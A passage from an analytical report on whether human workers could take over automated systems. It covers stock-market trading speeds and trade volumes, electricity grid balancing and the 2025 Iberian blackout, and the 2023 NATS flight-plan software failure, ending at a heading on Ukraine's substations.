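US stock trading averaged 23.3 billion shares a day in June 2026, according to *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a monthly briefing from the exchange operator Cboe. That is nearly 2,000 times the 12 million of 1968, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the older one covers one exchange and the newer one covers the whole US market, where about half of trading now takes place away from exchanges. June was also unusually busy. Cboe reported 17.4 billion shares a day for July, and Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) gives 16.4 billion for August.

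In the spring of 1968, the New York Stock Exchange averaged 14 million shares a day and the American Stock Exchange 7.5 million. July's volume was about 810 times their combined total. Including the shares that dealers traded by telephone in 1968 would lower the ratio.

However, clerks process trades, not shares, and trades are probably smaller now than in 1968. If the average trade in 1968 was 300 shares, the two exchanges handled about 72,000 trades a day. The Knight Capital accident of 2012, described below, involved about 100 shares per trade, and trades in one type of auction averaged 210 shares in November 2025, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025). At 100 to 200 shares per trade, July's volume comes to between 87 million and 174 million trades a day.

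A count of messages would also include orders that never lead to a trade. In 2015, the London Stock Exchange and its traders exchanged about 51 million messages a day concerning the shares of 350 companies. In 1968, the two U.S. exchanges had about 290,000 messages a day, if each trade needed two orders and two confirmations.

| Comparison | 1968, per day | Later, per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
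| Shares on the New York Stock Exchange and in the whole US market, June 2026 | 12 million | 23.3 billion | 1,940 |
| Shares on two US exchanges and in the whole US market, July 2026 | 21.5 million | 17.4 billion | 810 |
| Estimated trades in the same markets | 72,000 | 87–174 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| Messages on two US exchanges (estimated) and for 350 London stocks, 2015 | 290,000 | 51 million | 180 |

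Correcting for the different markets more than halves the ratio, but counting trades instead of shares raises it again. If the average trade in 1968 was 100 shares, the usual minimum, the ratio for trades would be 400 to 800. On any of these assumptions, the number of trades is now hundreds of times too large for the methods of 1968.

### Races between trading programs

A latency race begins when public news makes a quoted price out of date. Suppose a dealer's program is offering a share at £10.00 when a jump in a related price makes the share worth £10.02. Other programs try to buy at £10.00 before the dealer's program cancels the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the program whose order arrives first takes the whole profit, even if they all received the news at the same moment.

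Ordinary market data do not show these races because they omit failed attempts. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the complete message records of the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. It counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the same quote at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

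The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races between trading firms a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The quickest human reaction takes about 0.2 seconds, at least 20,000 times as long. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

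A typical race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the profits come to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in the world's stock markets, and that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks in one country, and using other definitions of a race, it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

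Rivals set the deadline for a trade, and it has become so short that chance sometimes decides the winner. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the first loser's but overtook it inside the exchange's computers. A dealer who went back to quoting prices by hand would lose every race, so only a rule that slowed every firm could close the speed gap.

### Price moves too quick for people

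*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that markets behave differently at speeds where people cannot intervene. A 2012 version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, describes 18,520 sudden price moves between 2006 and 2011. In each, a stock's price rose or fell at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds.

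Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of price moves lasting longer than a second fitted a power law, a statistical pattern common in financial markets. When they included shorter moves, the fit broke down at about 0.65 seconds for falls and 0.95 seconds for rises. A chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to notice that the king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that people help to set prices on timescales above this limit and that machines alone set them below it.

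In one model of securities trading, each trader chooses a strategy based on the last m price movements, which allows 2^(m+1) different strategies. Fast programs have time to process only a short price history. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so among 100 programs many will make the same move. The size of price swings then grows in proportion to the number of traders. With longer histories and more varied strategies, it grows only with the square root of that number.

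Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) offer a competing explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and traced 68% of them to "intermarket sweep orders". American rules generally prevent a trade on one exchange at a worse price than another is showing, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader using a sweep order can take those best prices and then keep buying or selling on a single exchange at worse and worse prices, even if better ones remain elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a rule about falling prices was responsible, because rises were as common as falls, but that objection does not apply to sweep orders, which can push a price in either direction.

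Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 very fast, extreme price moves in 100 American stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 moves occurred in one airline's shares on a single day. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before the moves began, and the largest jumps tended to follow periods of little trading. The researchers think that brief shortages of waiting orders explain many of the moves, and that it makes no difference whether people or programs cause the shortage.

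These findings weaken the case for a separate machine-only phase, since one person can start a half-second crash by sending a large order into a thin market. But such crashes are still too fast for people to correct by hand, as the events Golub and colleagues studied lasted 0.4 seconds on average.

### How late people arrive

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 900 points in less than five minutes, then regained most of the loss in the next fifteen. US regulators concluded that a trader's program had set off this "flash crash" while selling 75,000 stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the market. The program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Fast traders passed contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and let the program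 sell faster. The data company Nanex rejected this account and blamed floods of quotes and delays in price data.

At 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds, just after the price had reached its low for the day. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not execute them, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). The price steadied and began to recover after the pause, although the selling program ran until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. One episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. A committee could not have met in time to order the pause. Regulators released their findings 21 weeks later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

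Staff at Knight Capital, a large American brokerage firm, had more time to react but still did not prevent heavy losses. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the trading failure of 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders because it did not register that customers' requests had already been met. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

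Staff had received 97 automated e-mails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up and could not quickly identify its source. While looking for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way.

Knight's staff could have limited the damage by disconnecting the system, which takes far less time than diagnosing the fault, but the firm had no procedure telling them when to do so. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others.

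### How much traffic would disappear

Machines generate much of the traffic on an exchange, and the London data allow a rough estimate of how much. The 2.2 billion messages come to about 150,000 a day for each stock. Every order or cancellation produces at least two messages, one to the exchange and one back, so traders made at most about 75,000 orders and cancellations a day per stock.

Races accounted for 21% of trades in FTSE 100 stocks. If each of the 537 daily races in a stock led to one or two trades, the stock traded about 2,600 to 5,100 times a day in all. If a slower market needed four orders or cancellations per trade, it would have 10,000 to 20,000 of them a day in that stock, cutting traffic by 73% to 86%.

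The real proportion could be higher, because FTSE 100 stocks probably attract more messages than the smaller companies that bring down the average. It could also be lower, since some orders produce several replies. The estimate depends most on the assumption of four orders or cancellations per trade. If a slower market needed eight, only 45% to 73% of the traffic would disappear.

If high-frequency trading stopped, only some of its trades would disappear. Henrichs and colleagues cite estimates that high-frequency traders accounted for between 26% and 61% of US share volume at various times from 2006 to 2018. Some of those trades exist only because programs race one another. In others, a program buys from one investor at 10:00 and sells to another at 10:05, and a human dealer would have to take over that work.

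### Ways to slow a market

A trading halt gives people time once something has gone wrong. In June 2010 US regulators approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Price bands later replaced this rule. Five minutes is long enough for a dealer to check the news and withdraw a mistaken order, but Knight's staff failed to find the fault in 45 minutes. Price limits can also miss an accident spread over many stocks. Only 37 of the 154 stocks Knight traded by mistake had a price move of more than 10% with Knight accounting for most of the trading volume.

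Speed bumps operate continuously, delaying incoming orders by a fixed time. The American exchange IEX uses a delay of 350 microseconds, which lets it update certain prices before a fast trader can exploit the old ones. Some other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that would trade against an existing quote, so that whoever posted the quote has time to cancel it. Such delays can make some speed-based trading unprofitable, but they do not give people time to step in, since even the fastest human reaction takes more than 500 times as long as IEX's delay.

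The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price at which supply equals demand. Arriving a microsecond earlier would no longer earn anything. In the earlier example, the dealer's program would have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer at £10.00. If it failed to, the other programs would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.02.

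Cboe runs similar periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. Its European auctions reached a record €5.3 billion a day in January 2026, according to Cboe (2026), but the American version is tiny. It set a record on 26 November 2025 with 1,000 auctions, in a market that trades billions of shares. A voluntary auction cannot slow the whole market, because traders can still race on other venues that match orders one at a time.

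Auctions held every tenth of a second would still be too fast for people, but the method works at any interval. An exchange could hold one auction an hour, or one a day, and give everyone the same time to think.

### Which jobs people could take back

Trading volume is now too large to settle by the methods of 1968. If each trade took ten minutes of clerical work, July's volume would require 14.5 to 29 million hours of work a day, or 2.4 to 4.8 million clerks each doing six productive hours a day.

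A simple ledger greatly reduces the number of settlements, because firms can add up their purchases and sales of each stock and settle only the difference. Cboe counted retail orders in more than 9,000 securities in July 2026. If 150 firms each had a balance to settle in 9,000 securities every day, they would have 1.35 million balances a day, however many trades they made. If each balance took ten minutes to check by hand, 37,500 clerks could do the work. Going back to a five-day settlement deadline would give the clerks time to correct mistakes, but sellers would wait longer for their money, and both sides would face four more days in which the other might go bankrupt.

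People could match orders again only if trading changed. At a minute per trade, matching July's trades one by one would take roughly 240,000 to 480,000 people. If each of 9,000 securities instead had six auctions a day, and each auction took half an hour of work, 4,500 people could run them, provided a basic program sorted the orders by price. But there may be little reason to remove the software. The rules for matching orders are short and fixed, and Aquilina and colleagues guess that most computer science undergraduates could program them after a semester or two. The hard engineering problem is handling huge numbers of messages very quickly, and hourly auctions would remove most of that pressure.

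Deciding what to trade is the easiest job to return to people if everyone has an hour to decide, but nearly impossible to return if their rivals keep using programs. Investors can still judge whether a company is worth buying. Human dealers could not keep thousands of related prices in line from minute to minute, so they would quote wider gaps between buying and selling prices to protect themselves. Rosenblatt put the value of US share trading at about $934 billion a day in August 2026. At that volume, each increase in trading costs equal to 0.1% of the value traded would cost investors more than $900 million a day, though higher costs would also lead them to trade less.

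These arrangements would need new rules, trained staff and the agreement of every large trading venue, which could take years. If the software failed tomorrow, the authorities would have to close the market. The market already closes every night and weekend, so a short closure is a safe way to stop. A long closure would leave people unable to sell shares when they needed cash, and orders would build up, as they did during the Wednesday closures of 1968.

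## Balancing an electricity grid

An electricity grid has to match supply with demand every second of the day, so it cannot close while engineers repair its software, as a stock exchange can. Automatic devices do the fastest part of this work, and people and software share the slower parts.

### Frequency, voltage and dispatch

Alternating current in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, and the large spinning generators on a grid turn in step with it. If a power station fails, the other machines make up the loss from their own energy of motion, which slows them down. The frequency then falls by

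50 × P ÷ (2 × E) hertz per second

where P is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines in gigawatt-seconds. If P is 1.5 and E is 150, the frequency falls by a quarter of a hertz each second and would reach 49 hertz in about four seconds. Other generators have to raise their output before then. European rules require this response to start within 2 seconds and allow up to 30 seconds for all of it to arrive, according to the German university FAU (2025). If the response is too small, relays cut off some customers. More than a million people in Britain lost power for nearly an hour after a frequency drop in August 2019, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) recalls.

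People have never done the fastest part of balancing a grid. Steam engines had governors, which open a valve when the engine slows, about a century before the first public power stations. Control-room staff did the slower work of bringing the frequency back to 50 hertz in the minutes after the governors responded.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing reactive power lowers it. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that regulators on large generators adjust reactive power smoothly and automatically, while other devices work in steps. One of these is the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power when connected. Attendants in early power stations controlled voltage by hand, and Spanish operators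 still switched their shunt reactors manually in 2025.

Dispatch means telling individual power stations and batteries to change their output over the next minutes or hours. Engineers did this by telephone long before they had software for it. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), called National Grid ESO until October 2024, handles dispatch. NESO says only about 5% of the market used to need rebalancing, when there were fewer power stations and the weather had little effect on their output.

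### How many desks Britain would need

In late 2023 a software change cut the time an engineer needed to instruct a battery or other small unit from 30 seconds to 10. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Mechanism System Updates* estimated that this could raise the number of instructions from 100 to 300 a day for the same fifty minutes of work.

That December the operator also introduced the Open Balancing Platform, which picks a set of small units and sends all their instructions with a single command. Batteries received an average of 217 instructions a day in the three months before the launch, according to National Grid ESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2024). In the summer of 2024 they received 1,869 a day.

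Energy grew much less than the number of instructions, from 659 to 2,528 megawatt-hours a day, so the average instruction shrank from about 3.0 megawatt-hours to 1.4. At the old size, batteries would have needed about 830 instructions a day that summer. More than half of the 1,869 therefore came from splitting the work into smaller instructions, which is practical only when sending them takes almost no effort. Engineers working by hand could leave out many of these extra instructions.

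Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports that the control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026. That is about 6,700 a day, or 278 an hour. If each instruction took 30 seconds to issue, the work would require about 2.3 desks staffed around the clock, or 3.1 at 40 seconds each. With the shifts and holidays assumed earlier, NESO would have to employ 15 to 21 people for this. People could therefore issue the instructions at the average rate.

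Dyke counts "actions", whereas the 2024 figures are for "instructions". In a late 2024 report, NESO wrote that balancing actions had grown tenfold and battery instructions had grown by 940%, or just over tenfold. The two counts probably overlap a good deal, but NESO also trades electricity outside its main balancing market, and one action could take several instructions. If every action took two instructions, dispatch would need 4.6 desks instead of 2.3.

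June 2026 was also unusual. Extreme heat strained the grid from 22 June, and the energy regulator Ofgem ordered a review, according to NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026). *Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits* (Jones, 2026) reports that leaked NESO papers recorded five breaches of network limits on 23 June. NESO's chief executive has since resigned, and investigations continue, according to Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026). A calmer month might need fewer instructions, but these events do not show that engineers had too many to issue.

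### Bursts of work and the choice of units

Engineers may need to send many instructions at once when the wind drops or a power station fails. According to National Grid ESO's *GCDF* (2023), the operator designed the new platform to send up to 300 instructions in one run, at up to five a second. At that top speed, a full run would take a minute. The table shows how many desks people would need to keep up.

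| Workload | 10 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 40 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for June 2026 (278 an hour) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| An hour three times as busy | 2.3 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| 300 instructions in five minutes | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 300 instructions in one minute | 50 | 150 | 200 |

In principle, 150 engineers could split the largest burst between them, but most would have nothing to do for the rest of the day. NESO could avoid some bursts by using fewer, larger units.

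Engineers also have to choose which units to instruct. They can't choose by price alone, because the network limits how much power can flow from place to place. A battery that eases a shortage in one area may overload a line leading to another. By 2024, National Grid ESO had identified about 300 limits on flows through the network, and its control room closely watched about 35 of them on a typical day. Some limits applied to around 300 units, and a single unit could fall under several. The number of units had also grown by 55% since April 2021, to roughly 1,400.

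People still made many of the decisions in the workflow that National Grid ESO described in 2024. An engineer set how much power each zone needed, the software found the cheapest units that respected the network limits, and the engineer sent the instructions. When a line was close to its limit, an engineer picked units from a price list, and the software warned if the plan would break another limit. One sample screen showed that the flow would exceed a limit in 40 minutes, which is long enough for a person to work out what to do.

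The software also needed correcting. In a week of testing in March 2024, 11.7% of its instructions to small units were void. By August the figure had fallen to 1.6%.

### Skipped batteries

An engineer who is short of time may call on one large gas plant instead of twenty cheaper batteries. The industry calls this a skip, which NESO's *Skip rates* defines as an instruction at a higher price than an available alternative. The skip rate is roughly the share of cheaper options that the control room passes over, so a high rate can be a sign that dispatch is under strain.

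The average skip rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, fell from 59% to 49%. These figures depend heavily on how the skip rate is defined. The consultancy LCP Delta put the rate for batteries offering power at 81% in the first seven months of 2024, while a broader measure that NESO tried for a few days that November gave 20% to 25% across all technologies.

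Strain is only one reason for skips. A battery may be in the wrong place, run out of charge too soon or have to stay in reserve. The method also assesses each five-minute period separately, so a choice that saves money over a whole day can count as a skip. Engineers sometimes skip a battery on purpose. If they pay the owner of a battery behind an overloaded line to hold back its power, the owner may try to sell the same power in the next half-hour, and the engineers would have to pay again.

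Poor tools also contributed. The older dispatch program could not produce adequate recommendations for batteries until a software release planned for October 2024, so staff worked them out by hand.

NESO trained extra dispatch engineers, who were due to be working around the clock by spring 2025. The control room had also increased its staff's capacity in 2019 by opening a separate desk to instruct small units faster, according to Energy-Storage.news' *'Huge step forward' for flexibility* (2019). If the engineers were overloaded, adding more should have reduced the skip rate, and it did fall. But NESO also improved its software and changed how batteries report their availability during this period, so it is unclear how much the extra staff helped.

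Newer figures are less encouraging. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) found that batteries offered more than twice as much energy between June and August 2026 as a year earlier, while the amount NESO took barely changed. The share taken would therefore have fallen even if engineers had worked as well as before. But Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* reports that in August NESO took only 5% of the battery offers that were cheap enough to use. This measure differs from NESO's and overlaps with the half-year figures only in June, so both trends may be real.

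### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed after voltage rose too fast for people to stop it. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* in March 2026. The times below come from that report and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

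| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation in power and voltage |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain cut output by about 500 megawatts while voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with a loss of 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
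| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Operators had minutes to deal with the oscillations, and they succeeded by cutting exports to France and reconnecting power lines inside Spain, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). These steps also raised the voltage, because more lines were now sharing less power, so each carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. That absorption grows with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts it to a quarter, while the reactive power a line produces stays nearly constant. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

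Operators then connected reactors again, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. They could not connect the remaining 42% in time because each manual switching operation took time to decide on and carry out.

Many renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power, which lowers voltage, in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the initial 500-megawatt cut in output reduced absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power). The equipment that disconnected near Granada had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at other plants, whose protective relays then disconnected them too, raising it further.

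Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. If an operator had needed two minutes to notice the voltage rise, choose a reactor and connect it, the reactor would have been connected 82 seconds too late. Extra operators would have helped only if each had a standing order to connect a reactor at a set voltage, and a relay can follow that order faster. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors.

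### Why manual switching was only one cause

Much of the equipment that failed on 28 April was automatic. Relays disconnected some plants at voltages below the limits in the rules, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief surge pass. Rooftop solar systems, which grid operators mostly could not see or control, also switched themselves off. When the frequency fell, automatic schemes cut off customers as designed. Bialek explains that this removed more of the absorption that was limiting the voltage, so the voltage rose further.

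Conventional power stations should have absorbed much of the excess reactive power. Only ten were providing automatic voltage control that day, and few of those were in the south, where the trouble began. Several provided less control than the rules required. Operators could not see the shortfall in real time, according to pv magazine.

Spain also allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the limit in most of Europe is 420. Some plants could disconnect at 435, which left almost no room between normal operation and an emergency. UKERC notes that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had already asked for renewable plants to help control voltage and was waiting for the regulator's approval. Portugal already required this, and Bialek reports that the Portuguese grid had no voltage problem of its own before the collapse of Spain's grid brought it down.

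Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not replace the continuous control that generators were supposed to provide. After ENTSO-E's final report, Red Eléctrica insisted that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies.

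The panel's simulations support part of each side's case. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so the idle reactors mattered. But renewable plants that responded to voltage, or conventional plants that met their obligations, would also have provided some of that capacity without manual switching. More spinning machinery to steady the frequency would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

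### Which work people could take back

People are too slow to take over the first seconds of frequency response. Someone with a hand on a valve might start to turn it within two seconds, but people at hundreds of generators would all have to turn their valves by the right amount, day and night. The physics of the grid determines how quickly they must respond, though more stored energy would give them more time. A simple governor already does this job, so the grid has a well-tested, rule-based fallback that doesn't depend on complicated software.

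Routine voltage switching is neither too large nor too fast for people to take over. Spanish operators did it every day, and Ukrainian crews worked switches by hand to restore power in 2015. Continuous voltage control is too fast for people, and so is switching once a cascade begins. People can still prepare for a cascade before it starts. Spain's operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and 12:32, but voltages looked acceptable and they had no warning of what the next disconnection would do.

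Albustami and Taha have built a tool to give such a warning. It calculates whether losing one plant would push the voltage at others past their relay settings before the available controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian cascade, it flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the period it examined. Operators could use the warnings to connect reactors early if the tool had accurate data on relay settings, which Spain's operators often lacked.

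People could keep up with the average volume and speed of dispatch if they only had to issue instructions. The volume of work would be too much for them during bursts, and when they had to find the cheapest safe combination among hundreds of units. They could reduce that work by using large power stations and accepting higher costs. Batteries handled 2,528 megawatt-hours on an average day in summer 2024. A 400-megawatt gas plant produces about that much in six hours, and an engineer could direct it with a handful of instructions.

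This option depends on large plants being available. Zero-carbon sources supplied a record 98.8% of Britain's electricity for half an hour on 22 April 2026, according to UKERC, and NESO aims to run the grid for periods without gas. Britain had 7.5 gigawatts of grid batteries at the end of 2025 and aims to have 23 to 27 by 2030. If balancing actions also tripled, about seven desks on average would still be enough to issue them at 30 seconds each, but engineers would have far more combinations to consider and fewer large plants to fall back on.

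Engineers may also lose their older tools. In 2024, National Grid ESO planned to move manual instructions onto the Open Balancing Platform and retire the previous systems by March 2027. It also planned to run the platform in more than one data centre, so the first fallback would be another copy of the same software. If every copy failed, engineers could still telephone a few dozen large power stations, but they could not call 1,400 units every time the wind changed.

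## What happened when people had to take over

An outage is the closest thing to an experiment on how much work people can do when the software stops. The fallback rate is the amount they complete during the outage divided by the normal amount. The staffing estimates for content moderation and share settlement depended on guesses about handling time, and measurements from outages can replace some of those guesses.

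### Britain's flight-plan failure

Airlines have to file a plan for each flight through controlled airspace, giving the type of aircraft, its speed and its route. In Britain these plans go to NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic. Processing them was mostly manual work in the late 1990s. Software took over much of it in 2004. In 2018 NATS brought in a program called FPRSA-R, which finds the British part of each route and passes it to the system that controllers use.

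FPRSA-R failed at 8:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for air travel. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, had added waypoints to the airline's plan, as it routinely does. FPRSA-R found where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. It accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan, so it rejected two that Eurocontrol had added. The next candidate was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

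The aircraft therefore seemed to leave Britain before it arrived. FPRSA-R disconnected itself, as designed, to keep nonsensical data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

In a busy hour FPRSA-R processed about 800 plans. Staff entering them by hand could manage about 60, a fallback rate of 7.5%.

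Restarting the program did not help, because the Los Angeles plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped it each time. Engineers contacted the manufacturer after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it found the answer within half an hour. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure. FPRSA-R then processed the next four hours' worth of plans in about nine minutes. If there were 3,000 plans, staff working by hand would have needed 50 hours.

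Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 version of the program would have set the Los Angeles plan aside for someone to enter by hand and carried on with the rest. The manufacturer left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021. With that check, staff would have had one extra plan to enter by hand on 28 August.

### How the restrictions tightened

Controllers noticed little at first, because their system always holds the next four hours of flight plans. But stored plans go out of date as aircraft change speed, route or departure time, and with FPRSA-R down, staff had to enter every change themselves. They gave priority to aircraft already in the air, which left less time for new plans. They also had to deal first with messages from neighbouring countries' control centres about aircraft due to reach Britain within 30 or 40 minutes.

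NATS told the panel that manual entry cannot keep up with changes after about two hours, however many hours of flight plans the system holds. It therefore asked Eurocontrol to limit the number of flights. NATS put the first limit at about 75% of expected demand, which implies it expected around 480 flights an hour.

| In force from | Flights allowed an hour | Share of expected demand |
|---|---|---|
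| 11:00 | 360 | 75% |
| 12:30 | 60 | 13% |
| 13:00 | 30 | 6% |

The limit ended up at 30 plans an hour, half the nominal manual rate of 60. A fallback rate measured in the first hour of this outage would have been too high for the fifth hour.

More aircraft flew than these limits suggest, because the limits did not apply to aircraft already in the air or to departures from outside Europe and its neighbours, and NATS exempted another 365 flights individually. Over the whole day, 5,592 flights used British airspace, 74% of the 7,536 that NATS had forecast. The panel found no safety incidents resulting from the failure.

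The disruption lasted much longer than the outage. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that it affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were more than three hours late, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million borne by airlines.

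### Seven terminals

NATS had seven terminals for entering full flight plans, all at its control centre in Swanwick. Normally, staff used them to correct the few plans that the software rejected, and NATS had trained and rostered enough people for that job. Its other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but staff there had learned only how to make minor edits.

If all seven terminals are busy and together handle 60 plans an hour, each plan takes about seven minutes. Entering 800 plans an hour at that pace would require about 93 staffed terminals (800 × 7 ÷ 60).

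NATS gave the panel its own estimate that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock during the busiest seven months of the year, could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. With the working hours assumed earlier for the invented screening company, 200 employees provide about 720 hours of work a day, enough to enter 6,200 plans at seven minutes each. That is close to NATS's estimate, since 80% of the flights forecast for 28 August is about 6,000.

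That match depends on each flight needing only one entry. FPRSA-R handled about 800 plans in a busy hour when NATS expected about 480 flights, which suggests roughly 1.7 entries per flight. If every change took as long to enter as a new plan, the work would need about 320 people. Most changes are probably quicker to enter, but the work would still need hundreds of people.

Britain had a fairly small gap in volume and none in speed. Seven minutes is well within the 30 to 40 minutes' notice that controllers usually get of an aircraft approaching from a neighbouring country, and most plans arrive hours ahead.

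### Capacity that NATS chose not to keep

NATS argued against hiring the 200 people, and the panel agreed. People typing in that many flight plans would make more mistakes than the software, and those mistakes could endanger aircraft. Airlines also change their plans more often during a disruption, so the work would grow just when the staff were needed. The staff would have little to do until the software failed.

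Even if the extra staff prevented the whole loss, which they could not do at 80% of capacity, a failure costing £75 million to £100 million would have to happen every seven to nine years for them to pay for themselves. FPRSA-R had run for almost five years and processed more than 15 million plans before it failed like this. Quicker repairs look like better value. NATS can use stored plans for about two hours before it has to restrict flights, so a repair within that time would have avoided the restrictions. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site, and the panel recommended matching engineers' rosters to air traffic levels.

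So the 7.5% fallback rate reflects what NATS had kept ready, not the most that people could do. An outage measures only an organisation's retained capacity, meaning the staff and equipment it keeps ready, whereas a claim that people can never take a function back is about the feasible workforce.

Judging by retained capacity alone can lead to badly wrong conclusions. TikTok's moderators in the EU could screen an estimated 5% to 7% of uploads by hand, which is close to the share of work NATS could still do manually. But NATS could have closed most of its gap with a few hundred recruits, while TikTok would need 50,000 to 70,000 moderators.

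The panel was judging a standby workforce that might wait years to be useful, whereas the same people would work every day if Britain gave up automatic processing for good. That difference answers the objection, similar to Sahoo's argument about governments, that capacity nobody will pay for might as well not exist. Spread over about 1.3 million flights in seven months, £10.75 million comes to about £8 a flight. Having a second person re-enter every plan to catch mistakes would raise the cost to around £17 a flight, or 11p each for 150 passengers. Airlines would object to losing a fifth of their flights much sooner than to that cost.

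The amount of notice matters more than the money. At nine o'clock on 28 August, the available workforce was limited to the people who could sit at seven terminals. With a year's notice, it could probably have been several hundred people. So a claim that a function is past the point of no return means little without a stated notice period.

Even with notice, capacity can shrink if nobody looks after it. Typists need a working system to type into, and the panel understood that the people who know how to maintain FPRSA-R and the controllers' system behind it will have retired by 2030. NATS plans to replace both systems that year, but it has already missed an earlier target of 2015.

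### Ukraine's substations

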